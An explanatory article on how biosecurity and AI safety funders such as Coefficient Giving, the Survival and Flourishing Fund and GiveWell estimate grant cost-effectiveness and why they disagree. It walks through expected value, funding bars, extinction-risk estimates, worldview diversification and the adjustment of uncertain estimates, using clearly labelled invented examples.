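# Cost-effectiveness disagreements in biosecurity and AI safety philanthropy

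## What do funders of biosecurity and AI safety disagree about?

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent, detect and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, including deliberate ones. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its makers' intentions. Private foundations and wealthy donors fund much of the work on the worst cases in both fields, and this work is unusually hard to judge. When a grant succeeds, a catastrophe does not happen, and nobody can count the people it would have killed. Funders therefore have to estimate the benefit, and people within a foundation often disagree about the estimate or about how much weight to give any estimate.

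A hypothetical foundation has $10 million left in its biosecurity budget and must choose between two proposals that would each use all of it. A famous laboratory wants to develop a single drug against whole families of viruses, including undiscovered ones. A small non-profit wants to stockpile elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters, for hospital staff and water and power workers. The drug would attract more news coverage than the respirators, which would sit in a warehouse, possibly until the rubber degraded.

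Both proposals would fit the strategy of a real funder, Coefficient Giving, but that strategy is too broad to determine which one to fund. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists four pillars of its biosecurity work: protective equipment such as these respirators, rapid medical countermeasures, buildings hardened against germs, and detection systems that work without knowing in advance which pathogen to look for.

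### The basic terms

A grant is money a funder gives for a purpose without expecting it back. A programme officer is the staff member who finds, investigates and recommends grants in one field. The principal is the donor or executive who must approve a grant before it is paid.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the drug has a 1 in 100 chance of working and would save a million lives if it did. Its expected value is 10,000 lives, although it will most likely save nobody. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a pandemic arrives while the respirators still work, and that they would then save 30,000 people. That comes to 6,000 lives, so the drug is ahead. (All of these inputs are invented.)

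Counterfactual impact, meaning what happens only because of the grant, can reverse the ranking. If there is a 70% chance that another donor would pay for the famous laboratory anyway, the foundation's $10 million accounts for only 3,000 of the 10,000 lives the drug is expected to save. If nobody else wants to buy respirators, the stockpile grant still accounts for all 6,000 of the lives it is expected to save. Programme officers can discount too heavily for this, though. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds, points out that another donor may never notice a project, or may arrive after the founders have taken other jobs. But it also warns that other funders may have passed over a proposal for good reasons.

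A cost-effectiveness estimate is the expected good divided by the price, which gives 300 lives per million dollars for the drug and 600 for the respirators. The funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. With a bar of 700, the foundation would turn down both proposals even though it believes both would save lives. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, lists this in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) as one reason a group that Coefficient thinks well of may still be short of money.

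Funders use a bar because the next dollar should do about as much good in one programme as in another; otherwise, they should move money to the better one. In the letter, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, describes his organisation's history in these terms but also sees a limit to them. Many of its best grants cleared the bar by a wide margin, and they existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or more or less built the grantee organisation themselves. A funder who considered only the next dollar would judge that a poor use of staff time.

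### Who the funders are and who decides

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna by Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre on philanthropy. She and Moskovitz work through Coefficient, which she chairs. Programme officers there make the case for a grant and senior staff usually approve it, but the donors can overrule them, as Good Ventures did in 2024 when it withdrew from several of Coefficient's smaller causes. Tuna stresses her trust in specialists. She says that AI safety did not feel urgent to her for years, and that she let colleagues who were closer to it set the direction.

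Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which builds disagreement among evaluators into its procedure. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve outside evaluators each drew up a marginal utility function for every applicant, a curve showing how much good they thought the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn set similar curves for how much to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and he made the final adjustments.

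The results show how widely informed people can disagree. Evaluators on the fund's main track gave $12,000 to PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, while those on a separate track concerned with freedom gave about $1 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, received $1.2 million from the main track and $26,000 from the freedom track. Some of each gap is probably due to diminishing returns, because money from one track makes further money from the other less valuable. The gap was larger still for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $46,000 from the main track and $1.56 million from the freedom track. That gap is poor evidence of disagreement, since two of the six main-track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the institute and would be expected to recuse themselves.

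The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was for years the usual place to apply for a small or unusual grant, is closing. Its managers mostly did other work in the field and made grants part-time. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the old managers will direct about three-quarters of the remaining balance to existing applications and similar projects, and the rest will be a seed grant for a successor with full-time staff. Much of the money the old managers direct will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors choose evaluators to defer to and split the cost of grants that more than one of them wants to fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the successor will fund biosecurity work only where it overlaps with AI.

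The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its AI Resilience programme, which includes its biosecurity and AI safety work. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, announced Zaremba's role in March 2026 in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Neither Taylor's update nor Zaremba's essay *Resilience in the age of AI* explains how a proposal gets from programme staff to final approval.

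| Funder | Latest figures | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $400m in 2025; over $1bn planned for 2026 (80,000 Hours) | AI safety only |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9m from the 2025 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund); $20m–$40m expected from the 2026 rounds (Survival and Flourishing Fund) | All its causes; the 2026 rounds also take in climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement |
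| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3.7m left to spend (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*) | Mostly AI safety, including about $0.9m for the successor fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130m in grants nearing completion in spring 2026 (Zaremba) | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people, with no split |

Coefficient gives far more to AI safety than the other funders do. Muehlhauser forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, which fits the figure in the table. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient's giving was running at more than twice the previous year's level, and Smith reports that it is on track for $2 billion across all causes. AI would then account for roughly half of its giving. These figures predate the money that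 many funders expect from shares in AI companies.

Biosecurity funding is harder to measure than AI safety funding. Berger's letter reports that technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025 but gives no total for biosecurity. 80,000 Hours puts all biosecurity philanthropy at around $1 billion a year, of which only a small fraction goes to work on pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe. Tallinn's 2025 round included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that was also named to receive SecureDNA's grant on its behalf. The OpenAI Foundation's widely reported promise of at least $1 billion within a year covers all of the foundation's programmes, so the total should not be counted as biosecurity funding. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that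 more than $125 million has already gone towards open datasets for the life sciences.

### Flashy and rigorous

A foundation can rigorously evaluate a flashy project or approve a dull one with little scrutiny, although people who argue about these grants often treat "flashy" and "rigorous" as opposites. A grant is flashy when its appeal rests largely on novelty, scale, speed, prestige or visibility. An evaluation is rigorous when the evaluator states the assumptions, checks them against evidence, and works out how much the conclusion would change if they were wrong.

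A grant's prestige doesn't show whether it is cost-effective. Coefficient was the first major philanthropic backer of David Baker, who designs new proteins with AI and later won a Nobel Prize. Coefficient counts that prestigious grant among its best, though a funder choosing its own examples will naturally pick successes. Its first grant to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had little prestige. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project run by students, whose first cohort had five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

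A precise estimate can mislead a funder as badly as a glamorous project can. The non-profit with the respirators could give the foundation an exact price per mask, a tested shelf life and a headcount for every hospital, but its estimate of lives saved would still depend on the chance that a pandemic arrives before the masks expire. If that chance is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 5, the estimate falls from 6,000 lives to 600.

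Flashiness affects funding decisions. 80,000 Hours tells prospective programme officers that donors usually know less about the field than officers do and care more about whether a grant excites them personally, though donors vary a lot. An officer who believes in stockpiling respirators has to interest donors in a warehouse of them without overselling it.

### Four disagreements that look alike

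Suppose the principal turns down the respirators and the programme officer objects. They may disagree about the facts, such as whether the seals and filters will last 20 years, whether tired nurses will wear the masks through a whole shift, or whether the next pandemic will spread through the air. Evidence can change people's minds on questions like these. Berger doubted for years that AI safety was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, until repeated measurements of AI progress persuaded him. Sometimes one side has more information, which an outsider could easily mistake for a difference in judgement. The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for Tallinn's fund, named five AI safety groups that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient had not supplied it. Muehlhauser declined to discuss them individually but said that a group might be deliberately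 seeking other donors, waiting in a queue for review, or already holding a large grant that outsiders had not heard about. He added that he had unfavourable information about some of the groups in Tallinn's latest round.

Funders may agree on every fact and still differ over whose lives count, and when. Someone who counts only people alive today will value a stockpile of masks by the deaths it prevents in an ordinary bad pandemic. Someone who also counts future generations will care far more about the rare pandemic that could end civilisation, and may prefer masks for power-station crews to a drug that saves more people in likelier outbreaks. Funders must also decide how much animals count. Coefficient spends heavily on farm animal welfare, and Tallinn's fund describes its mission as the survival and flourishing of all sentient life. Trials of respirators can't settle these disagreements,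 and funders have no common unit for comparing grants. Coefficient's global health staff look for grants that do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but its AI staff do not use that measure. 80,000 Hours reasons that the AI grants must be about as good, because otherwise Coefficient would not make them, but this assumes that Coefficient compares the two kinds of grant correctly, which a sceptic would want shown.

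Funders can also disagree about how far to trust estimates. Two funders might accept the same invented figures, 10,000 expected lives saved for the drug and 6,000 for the respirators, and assume that no other donor will pay for either. One might fund the drug because its number is larger, while the other buys the respirators because they don't trust a 1 in 100 chance that nobody can check. 80,000 Hours reports that short calculations are common in some areas of philanthropy, while AI safety staff rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants. They keep arithmetic for smaller questions, such as a bill's chance of getting through Congress. Tuna values philanthropy's freedom to back ideas that "wouldn't survive a traditional cost-benefit analysis". Tallinn's fund asks every evaluator for numbers, but those numbers are still judgements.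 A better estimate of the respirators' value will not persuade a principal who distrusts such estimates.

Finally, the principal may accept that the grant is cost-effective but refuse it because of burdens and risks that do not appear in its budget. These include staff time, legal exposure and damage to reputation. Creating a new organisation, for example, takes far more work per dollar than renewing an old grant. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* recounts that many of the grants its writer was keenest on, such as money for individuals, for companies or for work close to politics, also created the most legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. The writer eventually began to limit which grants to consider. Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost", though he thinks philanthropy should often accept it. A grant can also backfire, as when advocacy provokes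 a political backlash against the cause it was meant to help. The programme officer who recommends a grant seldom bears most of these burdens and risks, which fall on the donor whose name is on the money, the host charity's lawyers, or other grantees in the same field. An officer and a principal can therefore be equally confident in the same cost-effectiveness estimate and still disagree about whether to make the grant.

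## How does a funder estimate the value of preventing a catastrophe?

The respirator stockpile came to 6,000 expected lives on the strength of two guesses: a 1 in 5 chance that a pandemic arrives in time, and 30,000 people saved if it does. Each guess bundles several others together. To see which of them matters, a programme officer has to separate them and then multiply:

*expected lives saved = probability of the catastrophe × deaths if it happens × share of the risk removed if the project works × chance that it works × counterfactual share*

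The cost of the grant divided by that product is the cost per life saved.

### One factor at a time

Suppose a non-profit asks for $10 million to build an early-warning network that would spot a new pathogen a few weeks sooner than hospitals do. All the values below are invented.

| Factor | Value | Expected lives after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the catastrophe while the network runs | 0.1% | – |
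| Deaths if it happens | 1 billion | 1,000,000 |
| Share of the risk removed if the network works | One thousandth | 1,000 |
| Chance that it works | 50% | 500 |
| Counterfactual share | 50% | 250 |

At $10 million for 250 lives, each life costs $40,000.

The probability has to cover the same years as the project. If the network would run for ten years, the officer needs the risk over those ten years. Using the risk for a whole century could overstate the benefit tenfold.

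The share removed is a fraction of the existing risk, which people easily confuse with a change in percentage points. Removing one thousandth of a 0.1% risk leaves 0.0999%. An officer who misread one thousandth as a tenth of a percentage point would conclude that the network eliminates the risk, and would overstate its value a thousandfold.

The network might not work at all, because the sequencing is unreliable, the staff leave or health ministries ignore the alerts. An officer who already accounted for those failures when choosing one thousandth would count them twice by multiplying by 50%. The counterfactual share then removes any benefit that would have occurred anyway, for instance because a government would have built a similar network. The total cost should also include costs that fall on other people. If health ministries had to spend $30 million running the sequencers, saving the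 250 lives would have cost $40 million in all.

Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in one produces a tenfold error in the estimate. If the network would remove a hundredth of the risk, the same grant would save 2,500 expected lives at $4,000 each.

Funders call this sum a back-of-the-envelope calculation, a rough estimate from a few inputs that an officer can make in an afternoon to see whether a grant is plausibly worth its cost. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* works through one for a cheap portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, use it in countries where lead paint is a serious problem, and get the lead out of the market. Staff put a probability on each step, multiplied their best guesses and arrived at a 0.16% cut in the world's lead burden. They valued that at about 23,000 years of healthy life, for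 a grant of $350,000. The scanner estimate rests on better evidence than the network's, because lead is poisoning people now and researchers can study how many. For a catastrophe that has never happened, funders also have to guess the probability and the death toll.

### The price of a life saved today

GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that recommends health programmes in poor countries, publishes estimates of what its grants pay to save a life, last updated in November 2025. On average from 2022 to 2024, saving a life cost $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through incentives for vaccinating infants and $5,500 through mosquito nets. The early-warning network would cost $40,000 per life saved if it removed a thousandth of the risk, seven to eleven times as much as these programmes, but $4,000 if it removed a hundredth, the same as malaria medicine.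 The choice between them therefore depends on how much of the risk the network removes, which no trial can measure.

A funder with another $10 million to give also needs to know how much it will cost to save the next lives, which can differ from the average. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a charity spends $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and then $2 million in places with less malaria, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million is spent pays $8,000. The cost per life saved varies as much among real grants. In March 2024, GiveWell funded malaria medicine in the Nigerian state of Borno at about $3,500 per life saved and in Togo at $6,500.

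### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far, the estimate of the network's value counts only people whom the catastrophe would have killed. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimate that loss by assuming that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. The loss would then be 16 million billion years of life.

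Suppose that 1 in 10,000 catastrophes of the kind the network guards against would end in extinction, and that the network cuts this risk by the same thousandth. It then lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10 million, but extinction would prevent so many future lives that the grant saves 400,000 years of life in expectation, at $25 each. If a funder counts only the 250 people alive today whom the grant is expected to save, and each would have lived another 50 years, it saves 12,500 years at $800 each. On the same assumption about lifespan, GiveWell's charities save a year of life for $70 to $110. Malaria medicine is therefore better value than the network for a funder who counts only people alive now, but not for one who counts future generations equally.

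Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether preventing extinction was a better use of biosecurity money than preventing ordinary attacks. They calculated the cost of saving a year of life as C/(N × L × R), where C is the money spent, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the years of life lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. They did not break R down into the chance that the spending succeeds and the share of the reduction that would not have happened without it.

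Millett and Snyder-Beattie used $250 billion for C, their estimate of the cost of keeping every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. They based this on a World Bank estimate of $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for the first five years. The World Bank had suggested that such systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and they assumed the same reduction in deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, because anyone who built a pathogen to kill everyone would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

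Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the remaining variable, N, the expected number of extinctions, in three ways. The first used an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and a natural one 0.05%. Nobody had checked whether the participants were good at such forecasts, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the answers were probably unreliable.

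Millett and Snyder-Beattie also based an estimate on the risks of research that makes viruses more dangerous. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a pandemic. They doubled this to cover deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

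Finally, they extrapolated from past terrorism and war. Deaths in both follow a power law, so events become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold rise in the death toll. For biological and chemical terrorism, that factor is about three. If the pattern extends to 5 billion deaths, any one attack has a 14 in a million chance of killing that many people. If there is one attack a year, and a 10% chance that such a death toll eventually leads to human extinction, the extinction risk is 1.4 in a million a year. Similar reasoning about biological warfare gave 0.5 in a million. No recorded attack has come near 5 billion deaths, so the method depends on the pattern holding far beyond the data.

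| Source of the risk estimate | Extinctions expected per century | Cost per year of life, future people counted in full | Cost per year of life, discounted at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 |
| Dangerous research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million |
| Past terrorism and war | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 |

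With future people counted in full, the highest cost is almost 13,000 times the lowest. The entire difference comes from the risk estimate, because the other inputs are the same in every row. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge this uncertainty and offer the figures only for comparing orders of magnitude.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's main conclusion is that preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity. But ordinary biosecurity is not very cost-effective itself. They estimate that using the same $250 billion to prevent attacks that kill tens of thousands of people would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life saved, and that preventing smaller attacks would cost even more. The cost for GiveWell's charities is thousands of times lower, and it falls within the range for the dangerous-research estimate even when every future generation is counted.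 When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits at 1% a year, as a government might, the lowest cost in the table is $770, well above GiveWell's. With that discounting, the two lower estimates of the risk give costs above even the $100,000 or so that rich countries will typically spend on a year of healthy life.

The results are also a poor guide to the value of any particular $10 million grant, because they give the average return on an enormous programme, and some small projects could have far higher returns. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point to the staff supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2017 there were three of them, costing less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

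### Setting the bar

A funder needs more than a cost per life saved to decide whether to make a grant. If every proposal arrived on the same day, a foundation could rank them by cost-effectiveness and fund them from the top down until the money ran out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant funded would be the funding bar.

A foundation needs a common unit to rank different kinds of grant. Coefficient Giving's unit for global health is $CG 1, the benefit of a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year. It values a year of healthy life at $CG 100,000, a figure chosen from a wide range. Most studies find that people would give up between six months and ten years of income for an extra healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 for someone who earns $50,000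 a year.

At that rate, Coefficient's bar of about 2,000 for these grants required them to add a year of healthy life for every $50. In July it halved the bar to about 1,000, or $100 for a healthy year, because it expects much more money to be available in future. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced the change. If Coefficient applied the new bar to the early-warning network and counted only people alive today, the version that removes a thousandth of the risk would score 125 and fail. The version that removes a hundredth would score 1,250 and pass, though it would have failed under the old bar.

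GiveWell measures value relative to the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. Since May 2026, its funding bar has been six times that benchmark. Coefficient Giving calculates that its own new bar is roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so GiveWell still turns down some grants that would meet Coefficient's bar. Narrowing that gap is Coefficient's main reason for directing so much of its increased spending to GiveWell. Converting between the two funders' units requires judgement. In December 2025, Coefficient revised its conversion method, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

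Coefficient Giving says that similar principles guide its work on pandemics and AI, but it gives no such number for them.

### The last dollar

A foundation receives proposals over time, and money it keeps this year can pay for something better later. It should therefore compare each proposal with its last dollar, the least valuable grant it expects to make with its whole budget. In the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained that each year a foundation should fund everything it finds that is better than its last dollar and save the rest of its money.

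In 2015 Open Philanthropy decided that every grant should do at least as much good as giving the money to very poor people, because it could give them almost any amount at any time in the next couple of decades. Those people had roughly a hundredth of the income of people in rich countries, so a grant that helped Americans had to produce more than $100 of benefit for every dollar spent. Open Philanthropy kept this threshold until 2019, then raised it.

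By the end of 2016, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky already suspected that cash transfers were too low a standard. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) described four ways Open Philanthropy might one day find billions of dollars' worth of grants five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. It might become convinced that the far future matters enormously, or that animals do. It might find that AI safety or biosecurity has room for that much money, or that something nobody had thought of does. He gave each an independent 10% chance, so the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. On average, the last dollar would do 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much good as the top charities, even if it did no good in the other 66% of cases. Karnofsky called the conclusion tentative and unstable, and said it was little help in choosing particular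 grants.

Cotra tried to calculate a figure for the value of reducing catastrophic risk. She looked for a way to spend a great deal of money without returns falling much, as is possible with cash transfers, and chose biosecurity because laboratory science is expensive. The money would fund faster vaccines and antivirals, including vaccines against whole families of viruses. She assumed that the world would eventually learn to respond quickly to new pathogens anyway, and that philanthropy would bring this forward by some months or a year. If it happened in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit would be some fraction of one year's risk of extinction from disease.

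She told 80,000 Hours that this came to about $200 trillion per world saved. The figure comes from dividing billions of dollars by a small reduction in the chance of extinction, and is equivalent to spending $20 billion to lower that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, $200 trillion per world saved is $25,000 per life, at least four times what GiveWell pays. Counting Millett and Snyder-Beattie's future generations as well, it is a little over a cent per year of life. The early-warning network cost $25 per year of life with future generations included, so it would be 2,000 times less cost-effective than Cotra's last dollar. Counting future people raises the network's value, but it also raises the value of everything else that might prevent extinction, so the network has to meet a higher standard.

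Cotra meant her number to be a conservative estimate, but some readers have taken it for Open Philanthropy's actual bar. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, a forum post, includes a table that lists the organisation's bar as a reduction in existential risk of 0.0005 percentage points per billion dollars, or $200 trillion per world. An anonymous respondent in the same table has a bar 20 times as high. Cotra thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective, and she was starting a new estimate that would focus on AI and divide the money among about ten projects. Her number also did not change how fast Open Philanthropy spent. It was short of suitable people and organisations to fund in these fields, so it already wanted to fund everything that was more cost-effective than its last dollar of spending.

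### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Foundations cannot run these calculations for every problem, so many first choose causes by three rough tests: importance (the size of the problem), neglectedness (how little others are spending on it), and tractability (how much of it extra spending would solve).

The tests apply the same arithmetic to a whole field. The network's catastrophe has an importance of one million expected deaths. If the world already spends $1 billion on preventing it, another $10 million is a 1% increase. If a 1% increase removes 0.025% of the risk, the money saves 250 lives. If the world spent only $100 million, the same grant would be a 10% increase and, at the same rate, would save 2,500. This is why neglected causes look good, although a cause can also be neglected because nobody has found anything that works. These figures are averages for a field, so a strong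 cause can still contain many weak proposals.

Choosing neglected causes also affects how staff spend their time. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her colleagues working on the long-term future had picked problems that perhaps ten people were working on, so they spent most of their effort finding people and persuading them that the work was reasonable. Her colleagues in global health had hundreds of options and used numbers far more.

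### Separate budgets for separate outlooks

On the figures above, Cotra's faster vaccines are several thousand times as good as GiveWell's charities if future generations count equally, and several times worse if only people alive today count. A funder who is unsure which view is right could multiply each result by the probability that the view is correct. But even with only a 1% chance that future generations count equally, this method rates the vaccines more than 50 times as good, and the funder would spend the whole budget on preventing extinction.

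Open Philanthropy adopted worldview diversification instead of following the multiplication to its conclusion. It set separate budgets for moral outlooks that it could not compare on one scale. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, there were three. The longtermist outlook aimed to protect the long-term future, mainly through biosecurity and AI safety. The other two aimed to help people now and animals now. She said the outlooks differed in temperament as well as doctrine. Staff who worked on present-day problems also cared about future people, but they distrusted a chain of philosophical argument that left only one goal worth pursuing.

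Karnofsky defended the split partly because working in several fields builds knowledge and keeps options open. He also worried that when unconventional work looked overwhelmingly cost-effective to him, he might be making some fundamental mistake. He didn't believe he could fix this by guessing the probability that he was wrong and putting it into the formula. His views also changed a lot, and switching between the minimum and maximum gift to GiveWell's charities each time would have moved more than $100 million a year, which no grantee could plan around. He proposed reviewing the allocations about once a year and making any cuts slowly.

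None of this settles how large each budget should be. Cotra described three methods for setting them to 80,000 Hours and favoured a mixture. A foundation could give everything to the outlook with the most at stake, divide the money according to how plausible it finds each outlook, or imagine the outlooks as people who strike a bargain before they know the facts. In that bargain, the longtermist would agree to give up money in a world where extinction was very unlikely, in return for more in a dangerous one. Cotra liked the idea but did not want to allocate too much of the money this way, because the bargain depends on what the parties expected beforehand, and nobody can say whether the world contains more suffering farm animals than they should have expected.

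The last-dollar estimate was partly a check on these budgets. Cotra thought it made little sense to give an outlook more money if the extra would achieve nothing by that outlook's own standards. Her $200 trillion estimate suggested that longtermist spending could reach billions of dollars and still do some good.

Coefficient still divides its money between worldviews, though its staff do not always agree on what counts as a worldview. In the July announcement, Alexander Berger treats GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest form of diversification in their own right, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks comparing the funding bars already accounts for this.

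### When a programme falls below the bar

Programmes that share a budget are held to the same standard of cost-effectiveness, and a programme can lose its place in the portfolio. Criminal justice reform in the United States was one of Open Philanthropy's first causes and belonged to the same portfolio as its global health work. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) announced that the programme was leaving. They wrote that large amounts could be given away more cost-effectively through GiveWell's top charities than through many programmes for citizens of rich countries, including this one. Such programmes struggle to meet the standard because, in Open Philanthropy's unit of value, the same extra income counts for far less when it goes to someone in a rich country.

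Robinson and Berger gave no cost-effectiveness figure for the programme, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the bar it was. The comparison with GiveWell was the first reason they gave for spinning it off. They praised the team and said that independence would help it raise money and pursue its own strategy. They also wanted to test whether Open Philanthropy should routinely start programmes and then spin them off.

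The team then became Just Impact, an independent fund and adviser to donors. Open Philanthropy gave it about $50 million over three and a half years, or roughly $14 million a year, down from an average of about $22 million over the previous six years. This fits Karnofsky's advice to cut slowly. Five other donors committed a further $39 million, according to *With More Donors on Board* (2021), an article in Inside Philanthropy.

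## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Under the optimistic guess, the early-warning network saves a life as cheaply as malaria medicine does, but the evidence for the medicine is far stronger. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that a funder should not treat two such estimates as equal, even if each is as likely to be too low as too high.

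Karnofsky compared choosing between grants to picking a restaurant. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one, because three good reviews could easily be a fluke. Ranking grants purely by their estimates is like choosing the new restaurant because its average is higher.

### Adjusting an estimate for its error

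Karnofsky's remedy starts with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of a grant before seeing the estimate, judging by similar grants. The estimate then moves the funder away from the prior, and a reliable estimate moves them further than a rough one. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, then:

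*adjusted value = (prior ÷ σₚ² + estimate ÷ σₑ²) ÷ (1 ÷ σₚ² + 1 ÷ σₑ²)*

Here σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior, which measures how much grants of this kind vary in their true value, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The formula is an average that weights each number by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation.

Suppose a typical grant does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. An officer estimates that a striking proposal would do 10 units, with an error of 3. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/9, so the adjusted value is only 1.9. A modest proposal has an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5. Its estimate gets a weight of 4, and the adjusted value is 2.6. The modest proposal is the better choice after adjustment, although its original estimate was less than a third as high.

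Estimates about catastrophes tend to be wrong by multiples, so a funder would apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose that grants like the early-warning network typically cost $400,000 per life saved, give or take a factor of ten, and that the officer's estimate is $4,000. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the adjusted cost is about $160,000. If it could be wrong only by a factor of about three, the adjusted cost is $10,000. (I.e. better evidence makes this grant look 16 times as good without changing the officer's best guess at all.)

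The adjustment also deals with the puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm some enormous number of people if you refuse. Even if you are 99.99% sure that the threat is empty, a large enough number makes it worth paying. Karnofsky assumed a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and supposed that a wild claim of size X has an error as large as X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100, so bigger unsupported claims count for less. He therefore objected to the common habit of multiplying a speculative estimate by 10% or 1% to be conservative, because a flat discount is the same however rough the estimate is.

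This result depends on assuming a bell curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, replied to Karnofsky that he too adjusted estimates towards a prior, but that normal and log-normal curves were wrong for cases like the mugging. If extremely valuable actions are rare but not vanishingly rare, the adjustment shrinks a large estimate less.

Choosing the prior is also difficult. Another reader, David Barry, took a rough published figure of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that only the best 5% of charities were that good. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness, or for $4,500 if they differ ten-thousandfold. Barry thought this was the real disagreement between Giving What We Can, which recommended such charities, and GiveWell, which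 did not. Funders of pandemic and AI work have even less evidence for choosing a prior, because they have no measured results to average.

### Why the top-ranked grant disappoints

Choosing the grant with the highest estimate also tends to overstate its impact. For example, an officer might compare three grants that would each save 100 lives. If each estimate is independently equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, the estimates are right on average. But the highest of the three is 150 in 19 cases out of 27, so the officer funds a grant with an average estimate of about 133 lives when it would save 100.

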